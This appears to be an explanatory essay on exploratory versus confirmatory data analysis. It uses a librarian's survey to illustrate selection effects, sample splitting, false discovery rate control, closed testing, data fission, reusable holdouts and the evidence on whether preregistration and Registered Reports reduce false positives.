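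On this view, a large gap in exploratory data suggests that the effect, if real, will be easy to find again. It need not be a reason to think the effect is real, because flukes can be large too. The librarian can work out how many students a new survey would need. For 80% power, it needs about 170 in each group if the true gap between commuters and residents is 15 points, and about 800 if the gap is 7 points. Searching tends to exaggerate gaps, so she should plan for one smaller than the 15 points she saw.

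### Saying what was expected

Gelman has argued since the 1990s that exploratory and confirmatory analysis do the same thing, and he restated the argument in 2025 in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*. In both, the analyst compares the observed data with what a model would produce if the study were repeated, because a result can only be unexpected relative to some expectation. In confirmatory work, the analyst usually states the model and makes the comparison with a number, such as a p-value. In exploratory work, she compares by eye and often leaves the model unstated. When the librarian notices that the commuters' bar on a chart is short, she is comparing the chart with an imaginary one whose bars are all the same height.

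Gelman advises making that reference model as explicit as possible, because clearer assumptions make it easier to find what is wrong with them. An explicit model also lets the analyst simulate data and compare her plot with the simulations (Gelman, 2004). The librarian could shuffle the survey answers a few dozen times, chart the twenty gaps each time, and compare her own chart with the results. If the divisions were independent and split the students evenly, the widest gap on a typical shuffled chart would be about 15 points, so the gap she found for commuters would not stand out.

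Gelman shares Tukey's respect for graphs and his interest in what earlier descriptions have missed. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) quotes Tukey's 1972 remark that exploratory graphs show what may be happening "over and above what we have already described". If the librarian's model already allows for differences between years of study, her plot will show only what those differences don't explain.

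Gelman and Tukey disagree about probability. Gelman thinks that Tukey went too far in abandoning models, and that Tukey's graphical methods depend on models anyway. Gelman also thinks people came to see exploratory and confirmatory analysis as opposites only because of the statistical theory Tukey had grown up with.

A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that someone who plots two variables may discover a straight line or a wave without having either in mind. The commenter quoted Tukey, who in 1962 praised the simple graph for being revealing under many different models. An analyst who sees a wave can still follow Gelman's advice by stating a model without a wave and simulating data from it. But treating exploratory and confirmatory analysis as one does not remove the problem of selection.

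### Publishing exploration openly

Researchers have little reason to disclose exploratory analysis if journals value only confirmed predictions. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, distinguish transparent exploration from intransparent exploration, in which researchers hide steps of the analysis so that the result appears to confirm a claim. Like Wagenmakers and colleagues, they would count only preregistered analyses as confirmatory. They accept that this will misclassify some work that was honestly planned but not preregistered. They also want exploration to be respected enough that researchers no longer feel pressure to disguise it.

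A 2023 article proposes that journals require authors to list, in the abstract, the claims they tested separately from the claims they newly formed. It recommends that researchers preregister even a bare intention to explore, which makes it harder to later present the results as planned. It also recommends that they share their data, their complete code and all its output, and keep a dated record of changes to the plan.

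Höfler and colleagues also advise researchers to publish only a few promising claims, because other people waste time on false leads. A researcher can be selective about what she claims and still publish all her results. Höfler and colleagues suggest putting every association in a public repository when the search space is modest.

Reporting analyses that disagree can also improve a hypothesis. In one example, people who follow a certain diet report a better quality of life, with p = 0.001 in an ordinary regression. A method that gives less weight to extreme values yields p = 0.450. Someone who reported only the first result would claim that the diet helps people in general. Together, the results suggest that a few people with extreme scores produced the difference, and the researcher can then ask who they are.

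The brain and behaviour journal *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer Registered Reports, created a format for exploratory studies in 2017. In *Exploratory Reports*, the editorial that launched the format, McIntosh (2017) worried that rewarding planned studies would devalue all the others. Researchers who use the format must upload their data when they submit and share them freely on publication. McIntosh urges them to graph the data as fully as possible and to estimate effect sizes, so that others can plan a follow-up. They may leave out p-values, since he considers conventional significance testing "arguably meaningless in the exploratory mode".

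McIntosh expects an open-ended study to offer excellent theoretical analysis and new predictions that others can test. Authors who want to draw a conclusion from the data need more compelling evidence than usual. He also rules out using the format to salvage weak experiments. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, mention other formats, including public laboratory notebooks and preregistrations that researchers extend step by step as a project moves from exploration to confirmation.

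Readers can learn more about how the authors found a pattern from a public notebook than from shared data, provided the notebook includes the unsuccessful analyses. Shared data don't show how the authors found the pattern, but they let a sceptical reader try analyses that the authors don't mention. Leaving out p-values doesn't show it either, though it removes a number that readers may misinterpret.

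### Describing each part of a study

Some psychologists would drop the labels "exploratory" and "confirmatory". They say "exploratory" can mean either that the researcher had no hypothesis in advance or that the statistical model builds in little theory, and one is often true without the other. A researcher can use a very flexible machine-learning model to test a prediction she made beforehand. Another can fit a model that textbooks call confirmatory, adjust it until it fits, and report only the final version.

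They would ask researchers to report how far theory determined each main decision, what they did to check whether the result would hold in new data, and whether they were trying to describe, predict or explain. The librarian would report that she wrote the questions from experience, used the data to choose the group, and has not yet checked the result on anyone else. A reader learns far more from this description than from either label, though it is too long for a search filter or a journal's checklist.

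The same problem arises in research on statistical and machine-learning methods, where the finding is usually that one method works better than another. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, argue that most experiments in their field are exploratory, although researchers present them as confirmatory. In a typical article, researchers show that their new method beats older ones on a handful of datasets. They choose the datasets, and they know their own method best. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of survival prediction methods in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the performance measure and how the results were combined.

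Herrmann and colleagues separate *method-developing* exploration, which aims at a better method, from *insight-oriented* exploration, which aims to understand how methods behave and when they fail. Knowing which kind a study is helps a reader guess how the authors selected their results. Researchers promoting a new method have a strong motive to report the comparisons it wins, but a failure can itself be a publishable finding in a study of why methods fail.

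In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 115 methodological articles from two biostatistics journals. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated hypotheses explicitly. In 92%, the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Authors often wrote that results were "as expected" without having said what they expected.

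Lange and colleagues recommend that authors state where each part of a study lies between pure exploration and strict confirmation, declare any stake they have in the methods they compare, and describe the trial and error behind a new method. They illustrate why a single label is not enough with a study some of them had worked on, which compared methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. The team had fixed much of the design in advance but had to make other choices along the way, and a follow-up study found that such choices could change the results considerably. Lange and colleagues place the study towards the confirmatory end of the range, but not at it.

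### What a reader needs

Most of these proposals come down to disclosure. If the librarian wants readers to be able to weigh her result for commuters, her report should contain four things:

- Everything she tried. This means all twenty divisions, along with any changes to which forms she counted or how she treated "don't know". A reader can then allow for the size of the search.
- How she chose the result she reports. A reader can give the hypothesis better prior odds if complaints about the closing time led her to the commuters than if she picked the smallest p-value.
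- All twenty gaps, with their intervals. The 95% interval for the commuters' gap runs from about 1 to 29 points, which already shows how little the survey settles. The other nineteen gaps allow a reader to shrink the estimate. Suppose the twenty gaps have a typical size (root mean square) of 8 points, and each has a standard error of 7. The variance of the true gaps is then about 64 − 49 = 15, and the shrinkage formula reduces the commuters' 15 points to 15 × 15/64, or about 3.5.
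- The test that would refute the finding. She could propose a single comparison of 800 commuters and 800 residents next term. If they turned out equally satisfied, the interval would run from about −5 to 5 points, which would rule out a gap of 7. The same result with 170 in each group would rule out a gap of 15 but not one of 7.

The first item is the hardest to supply in full. The librarian can publish a log of every analysis her software ran, but it won't include the charts she glanced at on paper or the comparisons she would have made if the forms had looked different. If she shares the forms with identifying details removed, other people can at least run the comparisons she left out.

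## Can the same data both suggest a hypothesis and test it?

The best test of the librarian's idea about commuters would be a new survey next term. Researchers often can't collect new data, though, because a trial has ended or the money has run out, so they have only the data that suggested the idea. Statisticians have several ways to search a data set and still draw a valid conclusion from it. All of them reduce statistical power somewhat, and most rest on assumptions that the researcher can't fully check.

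### Sample splitting

The simplest method is to divide the data. The librarian shuffles her 200 forms and locks half of them away unread. She explores the other 100 in any way she likes, settles on one comparison, and writes it down. Then she unlocks the remaining forms and runs that comparison on them once.

If there is no real gap, the test on the locked forms gives a false positive 5% of the time, whatever led her to the hypothesis, because chance patterns in one half are unrelated to those in the other. She doesn't need to know how many comparisons she made, which was de Groot's difficulty with exploratory tests. She can even improvise the search, as Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection*. Her estimate from the locked half also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the widest gap, provided she reports it whether or not it is significant.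 But the locked forms have to stay locked while she searches, which is where the brain-scan example described earlier went wrong.

Splitting greatly reduces power in a survey this small. With 50 students in each group instead of 100, her chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points falls from 57% to 32%. She can raise it to 44% by testing in one direction only, which is legitimate because the first 100 forms settled the direction. But she will test the commuters only if their gap is the widest in those forms. If the other nineteen divisions are independent and make no real difference, this will happen about 29% of the time, so her overall chance of success is about 13%. Using all 200 forms and requiring a p-value below 0.0025, to allow for twenty tests, would have given her a chance of about 18%. Splitting is more useful when she has lost count of the divisions she tried.

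In 1975, David Cox calculated how much statistical power a researcher loses by splitting the data in an idealised case, which Vovk (2020) reanalysed in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. In this case, one of ten groups has a real effect, four times as large as its standard error. A researcher who uses 40% of the data to pick a group and the rest to test it, at an alpha of 0.01, finds the effect 64% of the time. A test that uses all the data and corrects for the ten groups finds it 82% of the time.

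Cox also objected that two people who split the same data at random can get different answers. Vovk split simulated data sets 100 times each and found that, for effects of moderate size, statistical significance depended heavily on the split. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) calls this a "p-value lottery", a term from a 2009 paper by Meinshausen and colleagues. A researcher could also keep splitting the data until she got the result she wanted, so she should fix the split in advance.

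A better remedy is to split many times and combine the results. Averaging p-values requires a penalty, usually doubling the average. Vovk averages *e-values* instead. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if there is no effect, like the payout on a fair one-pound bet. An average of e-values is itself an e-value, so it needs no penalty. But the group chosen may differ between splits, so a large average in Vovk's example is evidence only that at least one group has an effect.

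Repeated splitting suits predictive models particularly well. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, rotates which part of the data is used for testing, so that every observation helps to test a model trained on other observations, then averages over many rotations. The calculation has to allow for the overlap between splits, and Fava proves a theorem that makes this possible for almost any kind of model, as long as the trained model approaches some limit as the data grow. Fava's method was better than earlier ones at detecting whether a model could predict which Ghanaian households would be poor 13 years later.

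### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A researcher who can list all her tests may prefer to use all the data for each. Dividing alpha by the number of tests controls the familywise error rate, but it is very strict if she can tolerate a few false positives. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the results she declares positive. (If she declares none, the share counts as zero.)

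Suppose a library association compares commuters and residents on ten services and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. It sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/10.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below its cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
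| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure finds the last p-value that meets its cut-off, here at rank 5, and declares that result and every result ranked above it positive. The third result therefore counts even though it misses its own cut-off. Dividing alpha by ten would have left only the first result positive, and making no correction would have left six.

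These cut-offs depend on the number of tests. If the association hid the four comparisons that found nothing and ran the procedure on the other six, the last cut-off would be 0.05 and all six would pass. If it had really tested twenty services, and the other ten all gave p-values above 0.05, only the first would pass. The librarian's 0.034 for commuters, the smallest of twenty p-values, would not pass either, because its cut-off is 0.0025.

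It isn't always obvious which tests to count. Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Among 15 outcomes, deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. That is too large for a familywise correction, which requires 0.0033, but it meets Benjamini and Hochberg's cut-off of 0.013 for that rank. The trial also made 25 other comparisons, which they treated as separate families. If they had counted all 40 together, the cut-off at rank 4 would have been 0.005, and the result for deaths would not have met it unless several of the other 25 comparisons also had small p-values, which would have raised the cut-off.

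The original proof assumed independent tests, and later work extended it to tests that are positively related in a certain way. The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the whole study, so any particular list may contain a higher share of false positives, or none.

### Closed testing

The false discovery rate guarantee also applies only to the whole list of discoveries. Suppose a list has twenty discoveries, of which nineteen are true but obvious, such as that commuters spend longer travelling, and one is a surprising fluke. The share of false positives is 5%, but if the researcher writes an article about the surprising result alone, the share in her article is 100%. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, mention this problem as a reason why the false discovery rate doesn't suit exploration, in which researchers want to pick out results that fit together.

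One proposal is to let the researcher choose any set of results after seeing the data, and then calculate how many of them must be real. The calculation uses *closed testing*, an older method for controlling the familywise error rate. She tests whether the data are compatible with no effect anywhere in each combination of hypotheses. She rejects a combination only if its own test and the tests of all larger combinations containing it are significant.

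Suppose three effects have p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20. The Simes test is one suitable test for a combination of *m* hypotheses. It is significant at 0.05 if, for some *i*, the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i* × 0.05/*m*.

- All three effects: the cut-offs are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. The second-smallest p-value, 0.03, is below 0.033, so the test is significant.
- Effects 1 and 2: the cut-offs are 0.025 and 0.05. The larger p-value, 0.03, is below 0.05, so the test is significant.
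- Effects 1 and 3: 0.03 is above 0.025 and 0.20 is above 0.05, so the test is not significant. The same goes for effects 2 and 3.
- Effect 1 alone: 0.03 is below 0.05, but the researcher can't reject this hypothesis because she couldn't reject the combination of effects 1 and 3. Effect 2 fails in the same way.

She can reject the hypothesis that effects 1 and 2 are both absent, so she can be 95% confident that at least one is real, but she can't tell which. If she follows up both, she should expect at least one success. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, she would declare both effects positive, but with a weaker guarantee. If she divided alpha by three instead, she would declare neither positive.

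She can check as many sets as she likes because all the bounds depend on a single event. Suppose effects 1 and 3 are in fact absent. She can't wrongly reject either of them, or the pair, unless the test of the pair is significant, and that happens at most 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, every bound she might calculate is correct. (The Simes test itself needs p-values that are independent or positively related in certain ways.)

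Goeman and Solari apply the idea to 16 possible side effects of a drug. The smallest p-value was 0.02, and no side effect was significant after either a familywise correction or Benjamini–Hochberg. A researcher might notice that three of the smaller p-values (0.04, 0.04 and 0.08) belong to diarrhoea, nausea and inflammation of the mouth. Closed testing, using a different test for the combinations, supports the claims that the drug causes at least one of these three and that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real. Both claims assume that the 16 tests are independent, which Goeman and Solari admit is disputable.

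Closed testing can also show how little a search has established. In data on 22 men, an automatic procedure picked four of ten body measurements as predictors of weight, with p-values from about 0 to 0.036. Closed testing guaranteed only that at least one of the four mattered. It would have guaranteed at least two if the researchers had chosen those four before seeing the data.

The researcher still has to list every candidate hypothesis in advance, which rules out the most open-ended exploration. Twenty hypotheses give over a million combinations to test, though shortcuts exist for some tests. Knowing that at least one of a pair of effects is real, without knowing which, also doesn't help a researcher who wants to name individual effects. In *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control*, Karmakar, Heller and Rosset (2025) design the tests so that whenever she rejects a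 combination, she can name at least one real effect in it. In their simulations with five and ten hypotheses, this approach found substantially more individual effects than existing procedures.

### Splitting each number

Sometimes dividing the data doesn't help. If the librarian has only one average score for each of twenty campus libraries and locks away ten, the locked scores contain no information about the library that looked best among the other ten. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to divide each score instead, by adding random noise.

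Let X be an observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance σ². The researcher generates Z, independent noise with mean 0 and the same variance, chooses a positive number t, and computes

search part = X + tZ,  test part = X − Z/t.

The covariance of the two parts is

Var(X) − (t × 1/t) Var(Z) = σ² − σ² = 0.

For normal variables combined in this way, zero covariance means independence, so she can search the first part freely and then run an ordinary test on the second. Both parts have the same mean as X, so both carry information about it. With t = 1, each has variance 2σ², the same as she would get from half the data. With t = 0.5, the search part holds 80% of the information and the test part 20%.

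The commuters' gap was 15 points with a standard error of 7. Suppose t = 1 and the noise for that gap comes out at +4. The search part is 19 and the test part is 11. If 19 is the widest of the twenty noisy gaps, the librarian tests 11 against a standard error of 7√2, or about 9.9, and gets a one-sided p-value of 0.13. If the noise had been −4, the test part would have been 19 and the p-value 0.03, although a search part of 11 might not have been the widest. Fission therefore has the same lottery problem as splitting. (Her twenty divisions also overlap, so the noise in the twenty gaps would need to be correlated in the same way.)

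The method depends on knowing the variance. If the librarian uses 7 as the standard error when it is really 10, the covariance is 100 − 49 = 51 instead of 0, and the two parts have a correlation of about 0.34. Some of the luck that made the commuters stand out then carries over into the test. Leiner and colleagues call the need to specify the error distribution correctly a key limitation. They also give methods for other kinds of data, but the two parts are often not independent, so the researcher has to work out the distribution of the test part given the search part, which can be difficult. Neufeld and colleagues note that nobody can divide a yes-or-no answer into two independent informative parts, so the librarian has to work with averages.

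Biologists often group cells by their gene activity and then test which genes differ between the groups, using the same data for both steps. Sample splitting fails here because the held-back cells don't belong to any group yet, and assigning them to groups uses up the data meant for the test. One study compared several methods on 1,000 cells of a single type, where there should have been almost nothing to find. Using the same data for both steps gave p-values that were far too small. Two versions of fission with independent parts did better, and one that allowed for dependence did better still, but all three gave p-values that were somewhat too small, probably because the data didn't quite follow the assumed distributions.

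A researcher can also correct the p-value for the selection itself, without adding noise. Suppose the widest gap after the commuters' 15 points was 14 points. The librarian would have picked the commuters only if their gap exceeded 14, so the corrected p-value is the chance that a gap exceeding 14 by luck also reaches 15, which is about 71%. If the next-widest gap had been 5 points, it would be about 7%. This correction uses all the data, but it requires a precise rule for how she chose, and informal browsing doesn't follow one. When the chosen group's gap is barely the widest, the confidence interval can be extremely wide. According to Neufeld and colleagues, adding a little randomness to the selection step makes such intervals much shorter.

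### Asking many questions of one held-back set

A held-back set gives a fair test only once. If the librarian sees the result, adjusts her hypothesis and tests again on the same locked forms, she is using those forms to search for a hypothesis as well as to test it. People who build predictive models are constantly tempted to do this, because they try one version after another.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*. The analyst explores a training set freely but can query the held-back set, or holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, such as the share of evening students who are satisfied, the program calculates the answer in both sets. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training set's answer. The analyst could have calculated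 that answer herself, so she learns very little about the holdout. If the answers differ by more, the pattern was probably an accident of the training set, and the program returns the holdout answer, also with noise added. Each such correction uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, a technique developed to protect personal data by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the answers. An analyst who can barely detect individual records can't tailor her hypotheses to them. The privacy parameter is 2B/(σn) for a budget of B corrections, noise of size σ and a holdout of n records, and smaller values are safer. A parameter of 0.1 lets one record change the odds of any answer by about 10%. With that parameter and ten corrections, 100 records would need noise of about 2 in answers that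 range from 0 to 1, which makes the answers useless, while 100,000 records would need noise of 0.002. The method is suited to large data sets. Even then, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout.

### Choosing the rules afterwards

Recent work gives researchers more freedom to make choices after seeing the data. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, extend closed testing to the false discovery rate by giving each combination of hypotheses an e-value instead of a significance test. They prove that every valid method for controlling that rate is a special case of this scheme. For several methods, a researcher can then look at the results before choosing among many sets of discoveries, switching to the stricter familywise standard if the results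 are strong enough, or, in some cases, choosing the error level.

The scheme also improves existing methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be. If half of the hypotheses tested are real effects, a researcher who aims for a false discovery rate of 5% gets at most 2.5%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) presents a version that uses this slack, never makes fewer discoveries than the original, and is valid under the same conditions. The number of discoveries rises from 767 to 801 in a data set of 4,289 hypotheses but stays at four for the 15 outcomes in the heart-attack trial. The gain is largest when many effects are real, so the new version helps little when only one of twenty patterns is real.

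### What none of these methods repairs

All of these methods deal only with chance. Suppose that 80% of commuters have paid jobs but only 20% of residents do, and that 40% of students with jobs are satisfied with the opening hours against 65% of those without, wherever they live. Then 45% of commuters and 60% of residents will be satisfied, which is the librarian's gap, although commuting makes no difference. This is called *confounding*. Both halves of a split sample would show the gap, and with enough forms the test would confirm it. The librarian can find the real cause only if she has asked about jobs and compares commuters and residents with the same job status.

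Poor measurement also carries over from one half of the data to the other. If commuters took "opening hours" to mean the hours of the staffed help desk, they would have misread the question in both.

These methods also cannot make the sample resemble the population of interest. Fava's guarantee, for example, concerns new observations from the same distribution as the sample. If the librarian handed out her forms inside the library at lunchtime, she missed the commuters who arrive in the evening and find it closed, and they may be the least satisfied students. To include them, she would have to survey students outside the library.

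## Do results labelled confirmatory hold up better, and can the label be trusted?

If planning prevents false positives, studies that fixed their analysis in advance should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies, and their findings should replicate more often. Researchers have compared such studies with others in psychology, economics, medicine and brain research. None of these comparisons is a randomized experiment, because authors, journals or funders decided which studies to plan in advance.

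### Registered Reports

The largest gap in psychology is between Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist, and ordinary articles. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles sampled at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

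Honest testing could hardly produce a 96% rate of support. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, tests with 80% power would support only about 80% of them, and many psychology studies have much less power than that. The 44% rate is easier to believe, because tests with 80% power and an alpha of 0.05 would produce roughly that rate if about half of the hypotheses were true.

We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to planning. A Registered Report fixes the analysis in advance and commits the journal to publishing a null result, so it removes two sources of false positives. Authors also choose the format. Someone who doubts a hypothesis, or who wants to repeat another team's experiment, gains most from a journal that promises to print the result either way. Registered Reports may therefore test less likely hypotheses than ordinary articles. Scheel and colleagues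 conclude only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

### Preregistration without a journal's promise

Most preregistered studies in psychology are not Registered Reports. Instead, researchers post a plan and then submit the finished article in the usual way. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, and later Toth and colleagues compared a mixture of both kinds with unregistered studies. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded Registered Reports.

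| Comparison | Planned studies | Results counted | Positive, planned | Positive, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | First hypothesis in each article | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | Over 60% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered only | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |

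Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 studies whose authors had earned a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize for publishing preregistered work, each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. Differences in topic are therefore less of a problem than in the other comparisons, and the gap in positive results disappeared.

The difference between preregistered and unregistered studies may have vanished partly because of how van den Akker and colleagues counted results. For preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. For unregistered studies, they couldn't tell which results had been predicted, so they counted everything in the results section except routine checks and tests labelled exploratory. This included many minor results, which are less likely to be significant than the one in the article's title.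 Van den Akker and colleagues think this lowered the share of significant results they found in unregistered studies. Counting only the headline result, as Scheel and colleagues did, raises that share.

The evidence on effect sizes is also mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others, whereas van den Akker and colleagues found means of 0.29 and 0.36, which did not differ significantly. Van den Akker and colleagues also found that preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and that 55% of them based their sample size on a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others. These differences are a reason to give preregistered results more weight, however the plan affected the analysis, because larger studies exaggerate effects less.

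Researchers who preregister may be more careful, more junior or more worried about their reputation for rigour than those who don't, so even these differences may not come from preregistering. Preregistration also doesn't stop journals from publishing only positive results. If a thousand librarians each preregister one test of a gap that doesn't exist, and journals publish only the fifty or so false positives, every preregistered article on the subject will be wrong.

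### Registration without a plan

Authors can register a trial with the American Economic Association without planning its analysis. The registry requires only basic facts about the trial. A detailed analysis plan is optional, and about half of the authors who register include one.

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines pre-registration and pre-analysis plans separately. It covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 reported trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of those also had a posted pre-analysis plan.

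Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below a threshold. By chance, results should land just above the significance cut-off of 1.96 standard errors about as often as just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that journals preferred significant results, but this method can't distinguish the two. Overall, the articles showed a small surplus. Registration alone made no detectable difference to it, but registration with a plan was associated with less p-hacking and less publication bias around the 0.05 threshold.

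Registered trials account for over 60% of the test results in the *American Economic Review* but under 5% in *Econometrica*, and authors working alone register less often. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for how scrupulous the researchers were, and economists who write an optional plan may be those who would have behaved well without one. They warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. Their method also detects only results that barely cross a significance threshold, so it would miss a researcher who kept searching until she found p = 0.001.

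The researchers posted a plan for their own study after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had plans. Because they can't prove that they ran no analysis before posting it, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

In medicine the difference is much larger. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

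From 2000, every trial in the sample was publicly registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and its investigators had to declare their main outcome beforehand. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, so their investigators could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one. If the investigators had been able to present those outcomes as their main results, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

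But registration arrived for all the trials at once, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline, and they considered other explanations. Later trials did not face tougher competition from existing drugs, since about 60% compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. Publication bias is unlikely, because nearly all trials of this size get published. But ordinary care for heart patients improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in designing many more of the later trials.

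A change in the type of main outcome doesn't explain the decline either. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones used a main outcome that drugs can shift fairly easily, such as blood pressure or artery width. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, about 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

### Do planned findings replicate more often?

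If planning works, we would expect fewer positive results, but a more direct test is to repeat planned and unplanned studies and compare how often their findings reappear. The broadest recent replication project doesn't make that comparison, though it gives a baseline. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team repeated studies behind 274 positive claims published between 2009 and 2018 and found a significant effect in the same direction for 151 (55%). Estimates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of defining success.

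In November 2023, a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to supply the missing half of the comparison. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, reported on 16 new findings from laboratories that had used preregistration, large samples and open methods. It put the replication rate at 86%, against 30% to 70% in some other projects, according to a news report headed *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The paper's 17 authors included Brian Nosek, head of the Center for Open Science, which runs a widely used archive for preregistrations, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment.

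The article stated that its analyses were preregistered. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) checked this statement against the public record and found that the analyses of replicability were not preregistered. The project was originally about whether simply studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies. A blog post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), reported that the project's linked files contained analysis plans for that "decline effect".

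The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The editors said that the article misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, that the analyses behind its title were not preregistered, that its reporting was incomplete, and that outcomes and analyses had been chosen "with knowledge of the data".

Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the case for the journal. She found that the article's "original discoveries" sometimes referred to effects in the pilot studies and sometimes to effects in the later confirmatory studies, so the 86% had no fixed meaning. The article also said that the pilots were preregistered, but she found registrations for only a handful. Two reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication. In a comment on her post, Gelman agreed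 that the problems were real but said that they are common in published research and that the retraction held this article to a higher standard than most.

The laboratories had not planned the measure that gave the article its title, whatever they had planned for their individual experiments. A reader who saw the word "preregistered" would have applied it to the whole article, including the analysis that mattered most. The public record let outsiders find the discrepancy more easily than they could have with an unregistered study, but only because someone opened the files. Neither the journal's review nor 17 experts in research methods had prevented the misstatement.

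Even if the analysis had been planned, the design could not have shown that the rigorous methods produced the high rate. All the laboratories used them, so there was no comparison group.

### How closely articles follow their plans

Undisclosed departures from preregistered plans are common. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* articles that had earned a preregistration badge. Only two studies followed their plans completely. Researchers disclosed every departure in one other study and no departures in nine. Most departures concerned sample size, which participants to exclude, or the statistical analysis.

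Van den Akker and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistered psychology studies with those in the published articles. About half of the articles left out a hypothesis from the plan, and more than half added one. The added hypotheses were not detectably more likely to be significant than the others, so it isn't clear that the changes served to produce positive results. Researchers may have written vague plans or dropped a side question to save space. Still, a reader who assumes that an article reports exactly the hypotheses in its plan will usually be wrong.

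Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier study of psychology experiments run through a shared survey programme, which made the original questionnaires available. About 40% of the published articles omitted some experimental conditions, and about 70% omitted some outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a review of 195 analysis plans in political science and economics, which concluded that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

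The label can also mislead about timing. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its authors had registered it before it ended. Under a stricter rule requiring registration before the trial began, 29 of the 83 preregistered articles still qualified.

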